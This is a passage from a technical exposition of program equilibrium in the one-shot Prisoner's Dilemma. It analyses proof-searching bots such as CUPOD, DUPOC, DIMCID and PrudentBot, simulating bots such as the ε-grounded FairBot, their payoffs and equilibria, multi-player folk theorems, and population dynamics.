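EvaderBot(k)(opponent_source):
    for each string s of at most k characters:
        if s is a valid proof that "EvaderBot(k)(CUPOD(k)) = D": return C
    return D
```

EvaderBot(k) looks for a proof that it defects against CUPOD(k), and cooperates if it finds one. The match goes as follows:

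1. Suppose EvaderBot(k) found such a proof. It would then cooperate, so the proof would be of a false statement. A sound system contains no such proof.
2. EvaderBot(k)'s search therefore fails, and it defects.
3. CUPOD(k) searches for a proof of the same statement, with the same bound. Its search fails too, so it cooperates.

The outcome is (C, D) for every k. CUPOD(k)'s player gets 0 and EvaderBot(k)'s player gets 3.

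EvaderBot was constructed for this example. The most similar published program is AntiBot, which searches for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself and cooperates if it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues describe AntiBot but don't match it against CUPOD(k).

Since its search always fails, EvaderBot(k) defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. The two programs differ only in how long it takes to prove that they defect. Against CUPOD(10⁹), DefectBot's player earns 1 and EvaderBot(10⁹)'s player earns 3.

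A CUPOD with a much larger bound K can prove that EvaderBot(k) defects, because a long enough proof can check every string of up to k characters and confirm that none is the proof EvaderBot(k) searches for. For k = 1000 there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ such strings, although a shorter proof may exist. But the other player could respond by submitting EvaderBot(K), and she doesn't need to know the exact bound. EvaderBot(K) also exploits CUPOD(k) if k is well below K, because a few extra lines would turn any proof that CUPOD(k) could use into one that EvaderBot(K) would find.

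Removing the bound doesn't help either. ContradictionBot always defects, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does. A CUPOD with an unlimited search would therefore cooperate with ContradictionBot and get 0.

An exploiter can be much simpler if the proof language requires any statement about a program to include the program's full text. A copy of DefectBot with a comment of more than k characters then exploits CUPOD(k), because the statement that this copy defects is itself longer than the k-character limit on proofs. Critch and colleagues abbreviate the opponent to "opp", which may avoid this problem.

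An opponent whose defection is easy to prove can't exploit CUPOD(k). CupodTrollBot defects only against CUPOD(k), and Duclaux and colleagues show that, for large k, CUPOD(k) defects in return. CupodTrollBot defects because its search for a proof of identical texts succeeds, and a short proof can confirm that by pointing to what the search finds. EvaderBot(k) defects because its search fails, which is much harder to confirm. A program that simulates its opponent and cooperates when it runs out of time has a weakness similar to CUPOD(k)'s.

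### Two copies of CUPOD(k)

Critch and colleagues ask what happens when CUPOD(k) plays a copy of itself with k = 10¹². A natural guess is that both copies cooperate, because proving defection seems to involve the same infinite regress as proving cooperation between two copies of DUPOC(k).

This guess is wrong for large k, when two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other. A short enough proof that the copies defect would make both of them defect, so the parametric bounded Löb theorem applies, as it does to two copies of DUPOC(k). Nobody has calculated how large k must be, so it isn't certain that 10¹² is large enough.

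A longer search thus leaves both players worse off. Two copies of CUPOD(10) find no proof of defection and earn 2 each, while two copies with a large bound earn 1 each. Many readers of Critch and colleagues expected CUPOD(k) to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC(k), because CUPOD(k) never exploits anyone.

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two institutions might cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well, while each is ready to defect if it becomes confident that the other will. If they open their records to each other, each could come to expect defection and so defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider adopting policies more like DUPOC(k).

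### DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k)

In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC(k) exploits CUPOD(k) for large k, and listed the question as an open problem. DUPOC(10) exploits CUPOD(10), since DUPOC(10) always defects and CUPOD(10) always cooperates. For large k, each program's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. Critch and colleagues saw no self-fulfilling statement in this match to which they could apply the bounded Löb theorem.

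An argument from symmetry looks promising. DUPOC(k) needs a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with it, and CUPOD(k) needs a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against it. Exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, and each of these two statements into the other. Suppose the exchange also turned every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two searches would then either both succeed or both fail:

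- If both succeeded, DUPOC(k) would cooperate and CUPOD(k) would defect. This is impossible because DUPOC(k) is unexploitable.
- If both failed, DUPOC(k) would defect and CUPOD(k) would cooperate, as the conjecture predicts.

But exchanging C and D in the two programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the checker represented C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a proof might become longer or invalid after the exchange. One search could then succeed while the other failed. Both programs would cooperate if only DUPOC(k)'s search succeeded, and defect if only CUPOD(k)'s did.

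Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem in 2026 by designing a proof system that treats the two moves alike. It has one symbol for each move and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, so exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

In arithmetic, a statement normally refers to a program by its code number, which doesn't change when the symbols for C and D are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave programs names that contain these symbols, so that the exchange turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k).

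With these changes, the symmetry argument works. DUPOC(k) exploits CUPOD(k) for every k, which is stronger than the conjecture, and Lean has checked the proof. More generally, any program and its mirror image make opposite moves when they play each other, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do.

The result settles the question for this proof system when both programs have the same bound. Critch and colleagues stated their conjecture for any system that meets a few general conditions, such as being able to write numbers compactly and check proofs with little computation. The conjecture remains open for systems that don't treat the two moves alike.

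Another match from the 2022 list, CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k), is still undecided. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. CUPOD(k) can't exploit CIMCIC(k), but they could both cooperate, both defect, or end with CIMCIC(k) exploiting CUPOD(k). Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k the outcome depends on whether two particular statements have proofs of at most k characters. Finding that either statement has such a proof would also answer the open question about how long it takes to prove that a search fails.

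### No equilibrium with CUPOD(k)

The table lists payoffs in CUPOD(k)'s matches, with the payoff to CUPOD(k)'s player first. The result for DUPOC(k) at large k assumes the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues.

| Opponent | k = 10 | Large k |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| DefectBot | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A copy of itself | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| EvaderBot(k) | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| DUPOC(k) | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |

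Two copies of CUPOD(10) cooperate, but they are not an equilibrium, because either player could earn 3 instead of 2 by submitting DefectBot.

Two copies of CUPOD(k) with a large k earn 1 each, the same as two DefectBots. Unlike two DefectBots, they are not an equilibrium, because either player could earn more by submitting a different program. Switching to CooperateBot would give both players 2, and switching to EvaderBot(k) would give the player who switches 3.

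If the program space contains EvaderBot(k), CUPOD(k) is exploitable and so can't be part of any cooperative equilibrium. If the space also contains DefectBot, CUPOD(k) can't be part of any equilibrium in which each player picks a single program.

CUPOD(k) may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when no program can exploit it. Suppose players may submit only CooperateBot, DefectBot and CUPOD(k) with a large k. CUPOD(k) is unexploitable here, but it cooperates only with CooperateBot. That match is not an equilibrium, because CUPOD(k)'s player could earn 3 by switching to DefectBot.

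Of the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, only DUPOC(k) exploits CUPOD(k) for large k. Using the payoffs from their simulations, they calculated every equilibrium among the eight, including those in which players choose programs at random. Neither player gives CUPOD(k) any probability in any of these equilibria.

With the payoffs used here, CUPOD(k) earns a total of 11 from playing each of the eight programs once, including a copy of itself. DUPOC(k) earns 15 or 17, depending on the answer to the open question about proof length. It does at least as well as CUPOD(k) against each of the eight, and better against both DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k).

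This advantage doesn't extend to every opponent. Duclaux and colleagues also describe DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except DUPOC(k). For large k, CUPOD(k) earns 2 against it, while DUPOC(k) earns only 1.

### DIMCID, which also cooperates by default

Critch and colleagues proposed another program that cooperates when its search fails. DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters for this statement:

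*If DIMCID(k) cooperates with this opponent, then the opponent defects against DIMCID(k).*

The program is meant to defect first against opponents that would otherwise exploit it. Critch and colleagues proved that for large k, two copies of DIMCID(k) defect against each other, and so do DIMCID(k) and CUPOD(k). They also note, as an easy example, that DIMCID(k) cooperates with CooperateBot.

Duclaux and colleagues show that this example is wrong for large k. In formal logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The statement that DIMCID(k) looks for is therefore true if DIMCID(k) defects, whatever the opponent does. This has the following consequences:

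1. Anyone with a proof that DIMCID(k) defects can add a few lines to get a proof of the "if" statement.
2. If that proof fits within k characters, DIMCID(k) finds it and defects.
3. "DIMCID(k) defects" is therefore a self-fulfilling statement. By the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID(k) does defect once k is large enough.

This argument works for any opponent. With a large enough k, DIMCID(k) defects against CooperateBot and earns 3, whereas CUPOD(k) never exploits an opponent. The same argument resolves another question from the 2022 list. DUPOC(k) and DIMCID(k) defect against each other for large k, because DIMCID(k) defects and DUPOC(k) can't find a proof that DIMCID(k) cooperates.

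DIMCID(k) is still exploitable when k is small. No proof fits within the bound of DIMCID(10), so it always cooperates, and DefectBot exploits it. The k required may also depend on the opponent, so the result doesn't establish for any particular k that DIMCID(k) is unexploitable.

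## A program that simulates its opponent

DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) try to prove what their opponents will do. A program can also run its opponent's code and see what happens. SimBot, the simplest program of this kind, runs its opponent on SimBot's own source code and copies the result:

```
SimBot(opponent_source):
    return opponent(SimBot)
```

SimBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. No deterministic opponent can exploit it, because an opponent that defects after reading SimBot's code also defects in the simulation. But two SimBots never make a move, because the chain of simulations has no end.

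This happens only because both players submit their programs at the same time. If Row submitted SimBot first and Column could read it before writing his own program, Column would earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Oesterheld made this point to Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP.

### Running out of time

A step limit ends the chain, but the program then needs a default move in case it reaches the limit. SimBot(n, C) runs its opponent for at most n steps and cooperates if the opponent hasn't finished by then. SimBot(n, D) is the same except that it defects if the opponent hasn't finished.

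When either program plays a copy of itself, the simulation always runs out of time. Suppose a copy could finish in t steps, where t is at most n. It would have to simulate all t steps of the other copy and then output a move, which takes more than t steps. This is a contradiction, so each copy needs more than n steps, and the other stops simulating it before it finishes. Two copies of SimBot(n, C) therefore cooperate, and two copies of SimBot(n, D) defect.

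SimBot(n, C) is exploitable. An opponent can count to n + 1 and then defect, which earns its player 3 and leaves SimBot(n, C)'s player with 0. A larger n doesn't help, because the opponent can always count higher. EvaderBot(k) exploits CUPOD(k) in a similar way.

SimBot(n, D) is unexploitable because it cooperates only if its simulation of the opponent cooperates. But its player earns only 1 against a copy, however large n is. Giving the two programs different limits doesn't help. The one with the shorter limit runs out of time and defects, and the other also defects because its simulation either returns that defection or runs out of time. Two copies of DUPOC(k) avoid this problem for large k because a short proof can replace the endless chain of simulations, whereas a simulation has to carry out every step.

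### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced the step limit with a small probability of stopping. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it does what SimBot does:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent_source):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise:          return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two copies play each other, the chain of simulations continues until one run happens to stop and return C. Each earlier run then returns the same move as the run it started, all the way back to the actual player, so both copies cooperate.

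The chain ends with probability 1. Each run ends it with probability ε, so the chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or about 1/ε if ε is small. With ε = 0.1, that is 9 simulations, or 10 runs including the first. The chance of 50 or more simulations is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. The two programs don't need the same ε. The chain ends as long as either has an ε above 0, so one player could even submit SimBot.

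A smaller ε makes the chain longer. Filan called this wasteful, because the programs repeat the same exchange many times, whereas the proof that two FairBots cooperate has a fixed length. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise such a match in advance, skip the simulations and return C, since the chain starts from C and every later run only copies it.

If a tournament limits running time, the grounded FairBot again needs a default move. Filan once entered a tournament for short JavaScript programs, which disqualified any program that ran for too long. Under such a rule, an opponent could use almost all of the allowed time before defecting, and the grounded FairBot could not finish simulating it, so the safe default would be to defect. Two copies of the grounded FairBot would still nearly always cooperate if ε were large enough for most chains of simulations to end in time.

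### Exploitable, but still in equilibrium

Under the definition based on moves, the grounded FairBot is exploitable for every ε above 0, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. When it does, DefectBot's player earns 3. Otherwise both players earn 1. The expected payoffs are

- DefectBot: ε × 3 + (1 − ε) × 1 = 1 + 2ε
- Grounded FairBot: ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × 1 = 1 − ε

With ε = 0.1, these are 1.2 and 0.9. DefectBot's player does better than against another DefectBot, but he would earn 2 by cooperating.

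An opponent might do better by cooperating only some of the time. Suppose it cooperates with probability q when it reads the grounded FairBot's code. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's expected payoff is

1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff rises with q and reaches its maximum of 2 at q = 1. If ε is exactly 1/2, the opponent earns 2 whatever it does. If ε is above 1/2, the grounded FairBot cooperates unconditionally so often that the opponent does best by always defecting. With ε = 0.6, for example, DefectBot's player earns 2.2.

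Two grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. The table gives expected payoffs for ε = 0.1, with the grounded FairBot's payoff listed first.

| Opponent | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 |
| A copy of itself | 2, 2 |
| A program that tosses a fair coin | 1.45, 1.6 |
| CliqueBot | 0.9, 1.2 |
| DefectBot | 0.9, 1.2 |

The earlier result for deterministic programs said that a cooperating pair is an equilibrium exactly when no program exploits either member. For programs that randomise, the condition has to be about expected payoffs:

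*A pair of programs that always cooperate with each other is a program equilibrium if and only if no program in the program space has an expected payoff above R against either of them.*

If two programs are in equilibrium and both players earn R, neither player can earn more than R on average by switching to another program. A program that randomises can still give an opponent T occasionally, as long as the opponent's average payoff is no more than R.

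Oesterheld states the theorem for slightly different payoffs, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and there ε can be as high as 2/3. The same calculation gives this limit, because the opponent's expected payoff is then 1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε), which rises with q if ε is below 2/3.

The calculation assumes that the opponent cooperates with the same probability in the simulation as in the match. This is true if the opponent reads the same text both times and has no other way to tell the two apart. If it could consult a clock, for instance, it might detect the simulation, cooperate there, and then defect in the match, which would earn its player 3.

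An opponent also gains nothing by running forever. Oesterheld suggests counting a program that never halts as playing a default move, such as defection. The grounded FairBot simulates such an opponent forever unless it cooperates at random, so the opponent earns the same 1 + 2ε as DefectBot.

### Tit for tat in a single round

Oesterheld compares the grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program game, the simulation that stops at random corresponds to the first round, and each run that copies it corresponds to a later round.

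Researchers who study repeated games measure a strategy's exploitability differently, by how much more the opponent can earn than the player who uses the strategy. An opponent that always defects against tit for tat gains a lead of T − S = 3 in the first round and never extends it. If each round has a probability ε of being the last, the game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the lead averages 3ε per round. DefectBot's player also leads the grounded FairBot's player by 3ε, or 0.3 when ε is 0.1. Oesterheld proved that programs built this way from other repeated-game strategies also inherit the exploitability of those strategies.

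### Two effects of the sucker payoff

Against DefectBot, a player who submits the grounded FairBot earns ε(P − S) less than she would by defecting. With S = 0 and ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.1. If S were −100, the loss would be 10.1, and her expected payoff would be −9.1. She could reduce the loss by choosing a smaller ε, but this would make the chain of simulations longer. A player who submits CooperateBot loses the full P − S against DefectBot.

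The sucker payoff also affects whether the pair is an equilibrium, but only when programs can randomise. The grounded FairBot reacts to a simulated move, which may differ from the actual move of an opponent that randomises. If the opponent defects in the simulation but cooperates in the actual game, the grounded FairBot defects and the opponent's player gets the sucker payoff.

Consider an opponent that defects with a very small probability d. It gains T − R when it actually defects, which happens with probability d. It loses R − S when the simulation shows a defection, which happens with probability (1 − ε)d. The chance that both happen is small enough to ignore. The occasional defections therefore don't pay if

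(1 − ε)(R − S) ≥ T − R.

With the standard payoffs, this again gives ε ≤ 1/2. If S rises to 0.5, a punished player loses less, and the limit on ε falls to 1/3. If S falls to −8, the limit stays at 1/2, because it is now determined by DefectBot, whose player never gets S.

If T + S is greater than 2R, two grounded FairBots are not an equilibrium for any ε above 0. For example, if T rises to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, an opponent that defects one time in ten against a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 expects about 2.10, more than the 2 it would get by always cooperating. Two CliqueBots are still an equilibrium, because theirs requires only that no program exploits them.

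### Against programs that search for proofs

In a 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that four programs, including the grounded FairBot, cooperate with one another. He used Löb's theorem to prove that the grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If Peano arithmetic proves φ, FairBot cooperates, because φ is the statement it searches for a proof of.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot, whether it copies FairBot's move or cooperates at random.
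3. Peano arithmetic can prove both of these steps, so it proves that φ is true if φ has a proof. By Löb's theorem, it proves φ.

FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so the grounded FairBot cooperates too. Oesterheld explains the result by saying that playing against the grounded FairBot is much like playing against a copy of oneself.

CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. For the grounded FairBot, this implication follows immediately from the code, so CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here.

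To handle the program's randomness in these proofs, Oesterheld models it as an endless string of random bits that the program receives as input. With ε = 1/8, for example, the program cooperates at random if the first three bits are all 0. The proofs then have only two cases to cover, strings that start with three 0s and all other strings.

FairBot paired with the grounded FairBot is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2, since no opponent of either program can expect more than 2. In practice, the player using FairBot would have to submit DUPOC(k) instead, with k large enough for it to find the proof. Simulating DUPOC(k) takes at least as long as DUPOC(k)'s own search, so a grounded FairBot facing it is usually just as slow.

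PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot can't prove the second condition and defects. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot replaces that condition and requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with the grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε, and the two programs then form an equilibrium.

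The grounded FairBot can also cooperate with programs that are too complicated to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as an example. The grounded FairBot relies only on what its opponent does in a simulation, not on why the opponent does it. Changes to the opponent's text, such as an added comment, don't matter unless they change its behaviour.

### More than two players

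In a game with three players, a program that reacts to both opponents has to simulate both. Each run then starts two more with probability 1 − ε, so new runs start faster than old ones finish. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 others on average, and the tenth generation of simulations contains an average of about 357 runs. The chance that a program ever finishes is ε/(1 − ε), or 1/9 in this case.

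A similar problem limits programs for two players. The grounded FairBot receives only one simulated move, so it can't follow grim trigger, a repeated-game strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Grim trigger depends on every earlier move.

Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program gets an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence starts 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The program then plays as follows:

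1. It runs every player's program, including its own, on the sequence starting from 0.04. Each program finds a number below ε immediately and makes its first-round move.
2. It runs them all again on the sequence starting from 0.35. Each program works out the first round for itself and makes its second-round move.
3. It now has a history of two rounds and uses it to choose its own move, as if this were the third round.

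All the simulations use the same sequence, so they all stop at the same number. Many of them are exact repeats, and if the program ran every repeat, its expected running time would be infinite when ε is small. Storing the results makes the expected time finite. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* also extends Oesterheld's approach to more than two players and to games with private information.

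### With shared random numbers

If all the players' programs read the same random sequence and use the same ε, their simulated histories match. The program game then works like a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem. Their programs can reach any payoffs the players could achieve by coordinating their moves, as long as every player gets more than her minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can force on her.

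This goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem in one respect. In the Battle of the Sexes, simulating programs can use the shared sequence as a common coin toss, which gives each player an average payoff of 1.5.

The method requires more agreement between the players than the original grounded FairBot does. Filan pointed out that there are many public sources of random numbers, and that players may not use the same one. Oesterheld accepted this drawback. If the players choose different values of ε, their programs still halt, but the match no longer corresponds to a repeated game.

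Players must also discourage each other from using private random numbers. In the programs that Cooper and colleagues describe, a simulation returns a special symbol instead of a move if the simulated program uses such numbers. The other programs can then punish that program. This can cause a further problem, because a program that detects one player punishing another has to determine whether the punishment was justified.

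### Without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own random sequence, the programs' simulations can produce different histories. A defection may occur in one program's simulation but not in another's, and neither simulation has to match the actual game.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

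Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout any one program's simulations. Each of the other two programs then has a 3/4 chance of detecting the defection. Their simulations are independent, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead, he gets about 10.66, and no mixture of the two responses lowers his payoff further. He gains either way, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. With shared random numbers, the other two programs would detect the defection at the same time, and hiring lawyers would hold him to 9.

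The Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs avoids this difficulty. Each player gets 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if she cooperates herself. Her expected payoff therefore depends only on how often each player cooperates, not on whether the punishment coincides with the defection. Cooper and colleagues call such payoffs "additively separable" and prove that private random numbers are then enough to achieve any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each gets more than her minimax value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation and the unequal outcome of 1.5 and 2.25.

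If T rises to 5, the payoffs are no longer separable. Cooper and colleagues prove a condition which implies that, in this case, their programs also cannot reach mutual cooperation in equilibrium without shared random numbers. With shared random numbers they can, because mutual cooperation gives each player 2, which is more than her minimax value of 1.

Other simulating programs can sometimes do better. For instance, if only one player's program simulates, it can run its opponent 10,000 times to estimate how often the opponent defects. If both programs did this, though, each simulation would start another 10,000. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that only simulate cannot reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

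This result requires a definition of working only by simulation. A simulating program could still compare source code indirectly, for example by running its opponent against a CliqueBot and learning from the result whether the opponent's text matches CliqueBot's. To exclude such comparisons, the definition also restricts which programs a simulating program may show its opponent.

Nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes simulation can support without shared random numbers. Oesterheld told Filan that he thought the question was still open even for two players. He also expects that programs combining simulation with proofs could support every outcome the folk theorem allows if they had shared random numbers, but nobody has published a proof of this.

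## A program that exploits unconditional cooperators

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, although DefectBot would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to earn the extra point while still cooperating with FairBot and with its own copies:

```
PrudentBot(opponent_source):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D": return C
    else: return D
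```

The first condition is the same as FairBot's, and it makes PrudentBot unexploitable because PA (Peano arithmetic) is sound. The second condition concerns the opponent's match against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this condition because it cooperates with DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
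| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

PrudentBot earns as much against each of these four programs as any of the four can. Two PrudentBots are an equilibrium, and so are PrudentBot and FairBot. PrudentBot and CooperateBot are not, because CooperateBot's player could raise his payoff from 0 to 2 by submitting FairBot instead.

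### Why the second search needs a stronger system

PA can't prove that FairBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, because such a proof would also prove PA's own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, its second search would therefore fail against FairBot and against a copy of itself, and PrudentBot would defect against both.

With PA+1, two copies of PrudentBot cooperate for the following reasons:

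1. PA proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.
2. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Each copy's second search succeeds.
3. PA can check the finite proof from step 2, so it proves that the second search succeeds. It follows, also within PA, that each copy cooperates if PA proves that the other does.
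4. This is the same circle as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again leads to mutual cooperation.

The same steps work for PrudentBot against FairBot. They would fail if PrudentBot used PA+1 for both searches, because PA+1 would then have to prove its own consistency.

The second system can be stronger than PA+1. Barasz and colleagues point out that a stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no risk, since PrudentBot's safety depends only on the first search. With PA+2, for example, PrudentBot would also cooperate with a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent cooperates.

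PrudentBot also needs to refer to DefectBot or some other third program. Suppose X is a modal agent that refers only to itself and its opponent, and that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it proves that FairBot cooperates with X. It also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since X's move depends only on what PA proves about its opponent's move against X, X cooperates with CooperateBot too.

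### The case for exploiting CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues consider the objection that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is good, because FairBot doesn't take advantage of an opponent that trusts it blindly. They reply that this view treats programs too much like people, and give a deliberately silly example.

Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of starting a large outbreak, but such a mutation is very unlikely. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot. Nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not making them sicker. Barasz and colleagues add that many things, from viruses to governments, show signs of goal-directed behaviour, so almost any of them could count as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma.

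They allow for two exceptions. A virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly might be worth negotiating with, but it would no longer be a CooperateBot. And if the host cared about the virus as much as about friends, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The second exception also applies when the other player is a person. Suppose Row values each unit of Column's payoff at w units of her own. She then values mutual cooperation at 2 + 2w and exploiting Column at 3, so she prefers to cooperate if w is above 1/2. If the players care only about the standard payoffs, Row has no reason to forgo the extra point. But exploitation lowers Column's payoff by 2 and raises Row's by only 1, so anyone who judges the outcome by total payoff still has a reason to prefer FairBot.

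No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because for any program X there could be an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that PA can prove cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot and FairBot earn 1. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they leave open how to make that idea precise.

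### CooperateBots among FairBots

PrudentBot's treatment of CooperateBot can also affect how well a population resists DefectBots. Suppose players are matched at random, and programs that earn more become more common. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot earns 2 in every match, the same as the FairBots, so CooperateBots can spread by chance.

If a fraction x of the population are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots, a newly arrived DefectBot earns

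3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x.

This is more than 2 once CooperateBots make up over half of the population. At 60%, DefectBot earns 2.2.

As DefectBots spread, CooperateBots start to do worse than FairBots. If DefectBots have a share d, then

- CooperateBot earns 2(1 − d) + 0 × d, and
- FairBot earns 2(1 − d) + 1 × d.

FairBot's lead over CooperateBot is d(P − S), where d is the share of DefectBots. In a population of 45% CooperateBots, 35% FairBots and 20% DefectBots, for example, CooperateBot earns 1.6, FairBot 1.8 and DefectBot 1.9. If the sucker payoff S were −8, CooperateBot would earn 0 in this population, and FairBots would replace CooperateBots much faster. DefectBot earns more than FairBot only while CooperateBots outnumber FairBots, so its advantage disappears as CooperateBots die out.

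PrudentBots can stop CooperateBots from becoming so common. In a population without DefectBots, let x be the share of CooperateBots and z the share of PrudentBots. CooperateBot earns 2(1 − z), FairBot earns 2 and PrudentBot earns 2 + x. CooperateBots therefore decline whenever any PrudentBots are present. Critch and colleagues suggested in 2022 that PrudentBots could eliminate CooperateBots, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. Once the CooperateBots are gone, though, PrudentBot earns no more than FairBot, so PrudentBots may become rare by chance and CooperateBots may return.

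### An exploitable program in a mixed equilibrium

An exploitable program can be part of a cooperative equilibrium only if the players choose their programs at random. Suppose the rules allow only CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, and each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2 and FairBot otherwise. Both players then always earn 2. A player who switched to DefectBot would earn 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against FairBot, which also averages 2. Neither player gains by switching, so the mixture is an equilibrium.

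Duclaux and colleagues found something similar when they calculated the equilibria among their eight programs. In every equilibrium where mutual cooperation is certain, each player submits DUPOC(k) with probability at least 1/9, and DUPOC(k) is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria. In another equilibrium, the players mix CooperateBot with OBot and EBot, two programs that can exploit or be exploited, and mutual cooperation occurs with probability 11/18.

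If the rules also allow PrudentBot, the half-and-half mixture of CooperateBot and FairBot is no longer an equilibrium, because PrudentBot would earn 2.5 against it. Among the four programs in the table above, no equilibrium gives CooperateBot any probability as long as programs lose no payoff by searching for proofs.

### A cost for modelling the opponent

CooperateBot saves computing time by not searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues suggested studying populations that include PrudentBots, with payoffs that account for the computing time for the additional search.

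A simple way to include the cost is to charge a program c for each level of □ in its definition, where □ means "PA proves". CooperateBot and DefectBot pay nothing and FairBot pays c. PrudentBot pays 2c, because its second condition in full is

□(¬□(0 = 1) → the opponent defects against DefectBot),

which has one □ inside another. The charge is the same against every opponent, although a real search takes longest when it fails.

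Even a small charge changes which program is best against each opponent. With c = 0.1:

| Opponent | Best program against it | Payoff after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 3 |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 1 |
| FairBot | CooperateBot | 2 |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | 1.9 |

Two FairBots earn 1.9 each, but they are no longer an equilibrium, because either player could earn 2 by submitting CooperateBot instead. So when searching lowers a player's payoff, two unexploitable programs can cooperate with each other without forming an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which each player picks one of these four programs is two DefectBots.

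Nearly full cooperation is still possible in equilibrium if the players choose at random. Suppose each submits CooperateBot with probability 10%, FairBot with probability 85% and PrudentBot with probability 5%. The expected payoffs against this mixture are

- CooperateBot: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.9
- FairBot: 2 − 0.1 = 1.9
- PrudentBot: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.9
- DefectBot: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

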